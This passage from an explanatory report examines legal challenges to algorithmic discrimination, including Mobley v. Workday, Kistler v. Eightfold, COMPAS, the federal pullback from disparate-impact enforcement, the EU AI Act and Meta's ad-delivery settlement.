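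His broader objection is that a model's statistics have at best a "nebulous" relationship with what happens to people. He argues that fairness is a property of the whole process, including how people use the scores and what chances applicants have to appeal. The Kentucky bail studies support this, since the same scores had different effects in different counties. He adds that hiring tools of this kind mostly screen people for low-paid work in shops and call centres. A bias audit cannot measure that uneven burden because it compares only people who face the same tool. There are exceptions, such as the computing and senior jobs that pymetrics screened for.

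### Repairs that followed measurement

The main reply to Narayanan is that measuring disparities has led organisations to fix some of them, and he gives several examples himself. Facebook introduced a system to reduce disparities in its ad targeting, though Narayanan cites later research as a counterpoint to the company's account of it. A British police force changed a risk assessment tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Amazon abandoned its résumé screener. Narayanan credits public scrutiny and legal pressure for such changes and calls that pressure a notable achievement, though he thinks such successes are rare.

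Amazon's own staff noticed the problem with its hiring tool, and the company dropped the tool before Reuters reported on it, so the example supports measuring bias more than publishing the results. PATTERN is a better example of outside pressure, because the Justice Department removed two inputs from it after public comments about racial disparities.

Most New York employers rent their hiring software, and Wright and colleagues point out that employers and their auditors usually cannot see the vendor's code or training data. An employer that finds a low impact ratio can complain to the vendor, change how it uses the scores or cancel the contract, but it generally cannot fix the model. The city made employers responsible for the audits because they are within its jurisdiction, while many vendors are based elsewhere.

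## Who can challenge a discriminatory outcome in law

New York City's law requires employers to publish statistics about their hiring tools. An applicant who believes a tool discriminated against her still has to bring a case under ordinary discrimination law, and she seldom knows enough to start one.

An early settlement over hiring software depended on an applicant who happened to test the software by applying twice with different dates of birth, and who got an interview only as the younger person. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, alleged that the tutoring company iTutorGroup had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company denied wrongdoing but paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle.

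That trick can reveal an age limit, which is disparate treatment, but not a disparate impact, because one person's results don't show how groups compare. A plaintiff needs data on many other applicants to show that a particular practice caused a disparity. Before suing under Title VII, an applicant must also file a charge with the EEOC within 180 days of the rejection, or 300 days in most states, and may not learn about the software until after that deadline.

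Criminal defendants are even less able to challenge a discriminatory outcome. Eric Loomis received a six-year sentence in Wisconsin from a judge who had seen his COMPAS scores. He argued that he could not challenge the formula because it was secret, and that the tool should not have considered his sex. The state's Supreme Court rejected both arguments in 2016, partly because he could check the information that went into his scores and because the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it required written warnings to judges about the tool's limits, including the questions about racial disparities.

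### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case on hiring software concerns Workday, whose customers use its platform to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegations that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday since 2017 and that every employer had rejected him. He said one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, and another was for a job whose requirements matched contract work he was already doing for the same company. His résumé showed a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, from which software might infer his race and age.

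Workday replied that the federal laws against hiring discrimination cover employers and employment agencies, and that it was a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin agreed in July 2024 that it was not an employment agency, since Mobley had found the vacancies himself. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Lin ruled that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to advance. A company that makes spreadsheets would not be an agent, even if an employer used one to filter out everyone over 40, because the employer alone chooses the criteria.

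Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case. A vendor sells a tool that it knows will screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, but its customers do not know this. The customers do not intend to discriminate, so if the law does not cover the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. The agent theory closes that gap. It also lets plaintiffs sue the vendor, which can repair the model when most employers cannot.

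It remains one trial judge's interpretation, applied to facts she had to assume were true. She dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool produces a disparity is not the same as intending it.

### The age collective and the rulings of 2026

In May 2025, Lin let the age claim go forward as a collective action. People must opt in to a collective action, whereas a class action normally includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them. The employer must also have received that result, unless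 the software rejected the person automatically.

The standard at this stage was low, roughly whether the claims were plausible. The main consequence of meeting it was that possible members would be notified of the case. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, so the collective might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that the alleged scale of the discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the lawsuit.

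Workday also argued that its tools would affect applicants differently at different employers. Lin thought statistics could still show the net effect of a common system. Relying on the net effect could hurt the plaintiffs, however. At pymetrics, the pooled impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, although one position in ten showed adverse impact. If Workday's results followed the same pattern, nationwide figures might look acceptable even though applicants for particular jobs had a good case.

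Several rulings in 2026 widened the lawsuit. In March, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law allows job applicants, as well as employees, to bring disparate impact claims (HR Dive, 2026). Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, so this ruling may be overturned on appeal. Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

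In June, Lin let the plaintiffs use California's discrimination law even for applicants who live in other states. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The ruling could matter well beyond this case, because many software companies are based in California. Lin also allowed a claim that the tools penalise signs of illness, such as medical leave. She struck out a new claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

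Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false, that its tools consider only job qualifications, and that its customers control their own hiring.

### Who holds the evidence

On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over the data from its bias tests, a ruling that may do more than any other to decide the case. According to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, attorney–client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. A company can therefore advertise that it tests for bias and withhold the results from people who sue it. Maatman and colleagues, who work for a law firm that advises employers, recommend that companies put lawyers in charge of such testing for this reason. The advice is sensible for a defendant, but following it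 makes the most informative tests less likely to become public.

Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' data on applicants. Workday's contracts let it release the data under a court order, but she held that this did not give it legal control of the data. Some outside organisations that the plaintiffs had subpoenaed were telling the plaintiffs to ask Workday, and Beeler encouraged everyone to work out a solution. She did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire.

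On 14 September, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify class actions. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, gives figures the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness. Employers received more than 356 million applications through the platform in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, about one for every 13 applications.

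At that average rate, the chance of receiving no offer from 100 applications would be less than one in 2,000. But applicants' chances vary, and someone with a 2 percent chance each time would have about a 13 percent chance of receiving none (0.98¹⁰⁰). With so many people applying, long runs of rejections must be fairly common, whatever the software does. Mobley's experience was enough to begin a lawsuit, but he needs comparative data to win it.

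In November, Workday opposed the class actions and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it. In their declarations, the plaintiffs described the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

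That comparison weakens the inference that a quick or unexplained rejection must have come from AI. It does not show that the features are harmless, since most applicants everywhere get rejection and silence. To test whether the features cause harm, an analyst would have to compare older and younger applicants' rejection rates with the features on and off, which requires the data the plaintiffs have struggled to get.

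Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether Workday's software causes a disparity or whether the company broke the law. If Lin rules for Workday, applicants could still sue individually, but few people would pay for a statistical expert to contest one rejected application.

### Kistler v. Eightfold

In January 2026, job applicants Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik took a legal route that avoids most of these problems when they sued Eightfold, a hiring software company, in a California state court. According to HR Dive, they allege that Eightfold gathered personal information from unverified outside sources and ranked candidates by "likelihood of success" without their knowledge or consent. Eightfold has denied scraping social media and says it relies on data from candidates and its customers.

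The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold's rankings are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, like background checks. If so, an employer would need an applicant's written permission to obtain one and would have to provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. Applicants could dispute mistakes, and Eightfold would have to investigate. For wilful violations, a court can award each person $100 to $1,000 without proof of financial loss.

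Kistler and Bhaumik do not have to show that any group did worse, so the good results Eightfold published for its own product would not be a defence. The main dispute is likely to be whether Eightfold compiles reports about people or only supplies software that employers use to analyse their own records. A victory would let applicants see the rankings, and some might then find grounds for a discrimination claim, but it would not itself establish that the rankings were unfair.

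### The federal retreat

While these cases have been in court, the federal government has been withdrawing from disparate impact enforcement. Its main steps differ in legal force:

| Date | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | Executive Order 14281 tells agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority | Directs federal agencies; changes no statute |
| 9 June 2026 | Justice Department opinion calls the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines unconstitutional | Guides the executive branch; does not bind courts |
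| 21 July 2026 | CFPB rule removing disparate impact from Regulation B takes effect | A binding regulation, which opponents have challenged in court |
| Planned | EEOC to rescind the 1978 selection guidelines, including the four-fifths rule | The guidelines are not law, though courts have often relied on them |

Federal agencies acted on the executive order within months. In September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive its funding, which include many police departments and courts. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already barred private citizens from suing under those rules, so the repeal removed the only means of enforcing them.

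On 30 June 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind documents on voluntary affirmative action, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). That vote is separate from the commission's plan for the selection guidelines.

The change to Regulation B is the most important one for lenders. The CFPB reasoned that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, unlike Title VII, has no wording about the effects of a practice. Several courts have assumed that the Act covers disparate impact, but the Supreme Court has never settled the question, and a borrower can still argue that it does. But the Act protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, so suing over decisions made while the rule is in force will be risky.

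### Whether disparate impact law encourages discrimination

The government mainly argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will protect themselves by choosing people by race. The Justice Department says the EEOC's guidelines "pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination". The department would let an employer justify a test by showing that it is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the test directly caused the disparity and identify an alternative that works equally well with a smaller disparity.

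This concern has some merit. New Haven discarded its firefighters' exam results for this reason. An employer that wants to avoid legal trouble could also quietly adjust its hiring to keep every impact ratio above 0.8.

Former EEOC leaders, including two past chairs, published a reply on 1 July, which Husch Blackwell summarises. They argue that the opinion offers no evidence that the usual interpretation pushes employers into race-based decisions. They also say it relies on an opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia in the New Haven case that no other justice joined. In their view, it ignores the majority's solution of requiring strong evidence of likely liability before an employer takes race-conscious action.

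The former officials seem to have the stronger legal argument, because Congress wrote the three-step legal test into Title VII in 1991. An employer whose test produces unequal results can keep it if it is job-related and necessary. In *Griggs*, Duke Power could have complied without considering any applicant's race by dropping a diploma requirement that it had never studied. The government's concern is stronger when employers change individual results than when they replace a poor test.

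The opinion's standard would be especially hard to meet in challenges to software. A plaintiff would generally need to test a hiring model and an alternative on applicants' records to show that the alternative works equally well, but Beeler refused to make Workday produce its customers' data on applicants. The former officials call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated decisions.

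### What survives

Title VII has not changed. As Husch Blackwell advises employers, private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims, and courts will apply the statute and existing precedents. Applicants mostly lose the benefit of EEOC investigations, because the agency can demand an employer's records before anyone files a lawsuit and applicants cannot.

In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, but said courts should require proof that a particular policy caused the disparity. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate-impact regulation, but the department cannot overturn the Court's decision. The Act applies to mortgages, so a mortgage applicant is in a stronger position to bring a disparate-impact claim than someone seeking a credit card or a student loan.

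State law fills some of the gap. Massachusetts showed in its settlement with Earnest that a state can investigate a lender's model without federal help. California's employment regulations have explicitly covered automated decision systems since October 2025. Illinois has barred employers since January 2026 from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, whatever the employer intended.

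Colorado went further in 2024 by passing a law that would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Legislators delayed it until the end of June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026. The new law, due to take effect in January 2027, replaces the general duty of care with requirements for notice, explanations of unfavourable decisions, and opportunities to correct data and ask for human review. These rights would help people find out what happened to them, but they do not require anyone to look for disparities.

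### The EU's AI Act

The European Union requires more of companies before anyone complains. Its AI Act classifies as high-risk most systems that screen job applicants, score individuals' creditworthiness or assess the risk that someone will reoffend. Vendors must examine the training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. They must also document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Organizations that use these systems must monitor them, keep their logs and tell people when a system is used to make decisions about them. Public bodies and lenders that use them must also assess the systems' likely effects on fundamental rights.

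These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. The Act sets no impact ratio or other limit on disparities. People can complain to a regulator and ask a deployer to explain the system's role in a decision, but anyone seeking compensation for discrimination must generally rely on older equality laws.

Those laws give some help to applicants who lack evidence. In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of Galina Meister, an engineer whom a German company had twice refused to interview. She had no right to learn whether it had hired someone else, but the court held that a judge could treat the company's refusal to disclose any information as one of the facts pointing to discrimination. If those facts together are strong enough, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate.

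### Meta's advertising settlement

One American case led a company to rebuild part of a working algorithm. Advertisers on Facebook choose an eligible audience, and Meta's software decides who in that audience sees the advertisement. In June 2022, the Justice Department alleged that this software had decided who saw housing advertisements partly by race and sex, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. The complaint alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Meta settled without admitting the allegations. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act, withdrew a tool for finding people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System.

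The system compares the sex and estimated race of the people who have seen an advertisement with those of the eligible audience. If women make up half of the eligible audience but only 40 percent of views, it adjusts Meta's bids for later advertising slots to narrow the gap. Meta launched it for housing in January 2023 and agreed to extend it to jobs and credit. The settlement set numerical targets, which made it much easier to enforce than a promise to be fair. By the end of 2023, the gap had to be no more than 10 percent for 91.7 percent of housing advertisements by sex, and for 81 percent by race.

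In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the result by running real advertisements with only the tools available to any advertiser. They found that the system reduced the differences but also raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people.

Imana and colleagues traced part of the problem to the settlement's terms. Its targets count views, so showing the same advertisement repeatedly to a few women can improve the figures without reaching any more women. Meta could also comply by showing an advertisement to fewer men. If 600 men and 400 women would have seen a housing advertisement, cutting the number of men to 400 removes the disparity without telling any more women about the home. They tested their own simpler method, which reached more people in every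 group at a lower cost than Meta's system, so the extra expense was avoidable.
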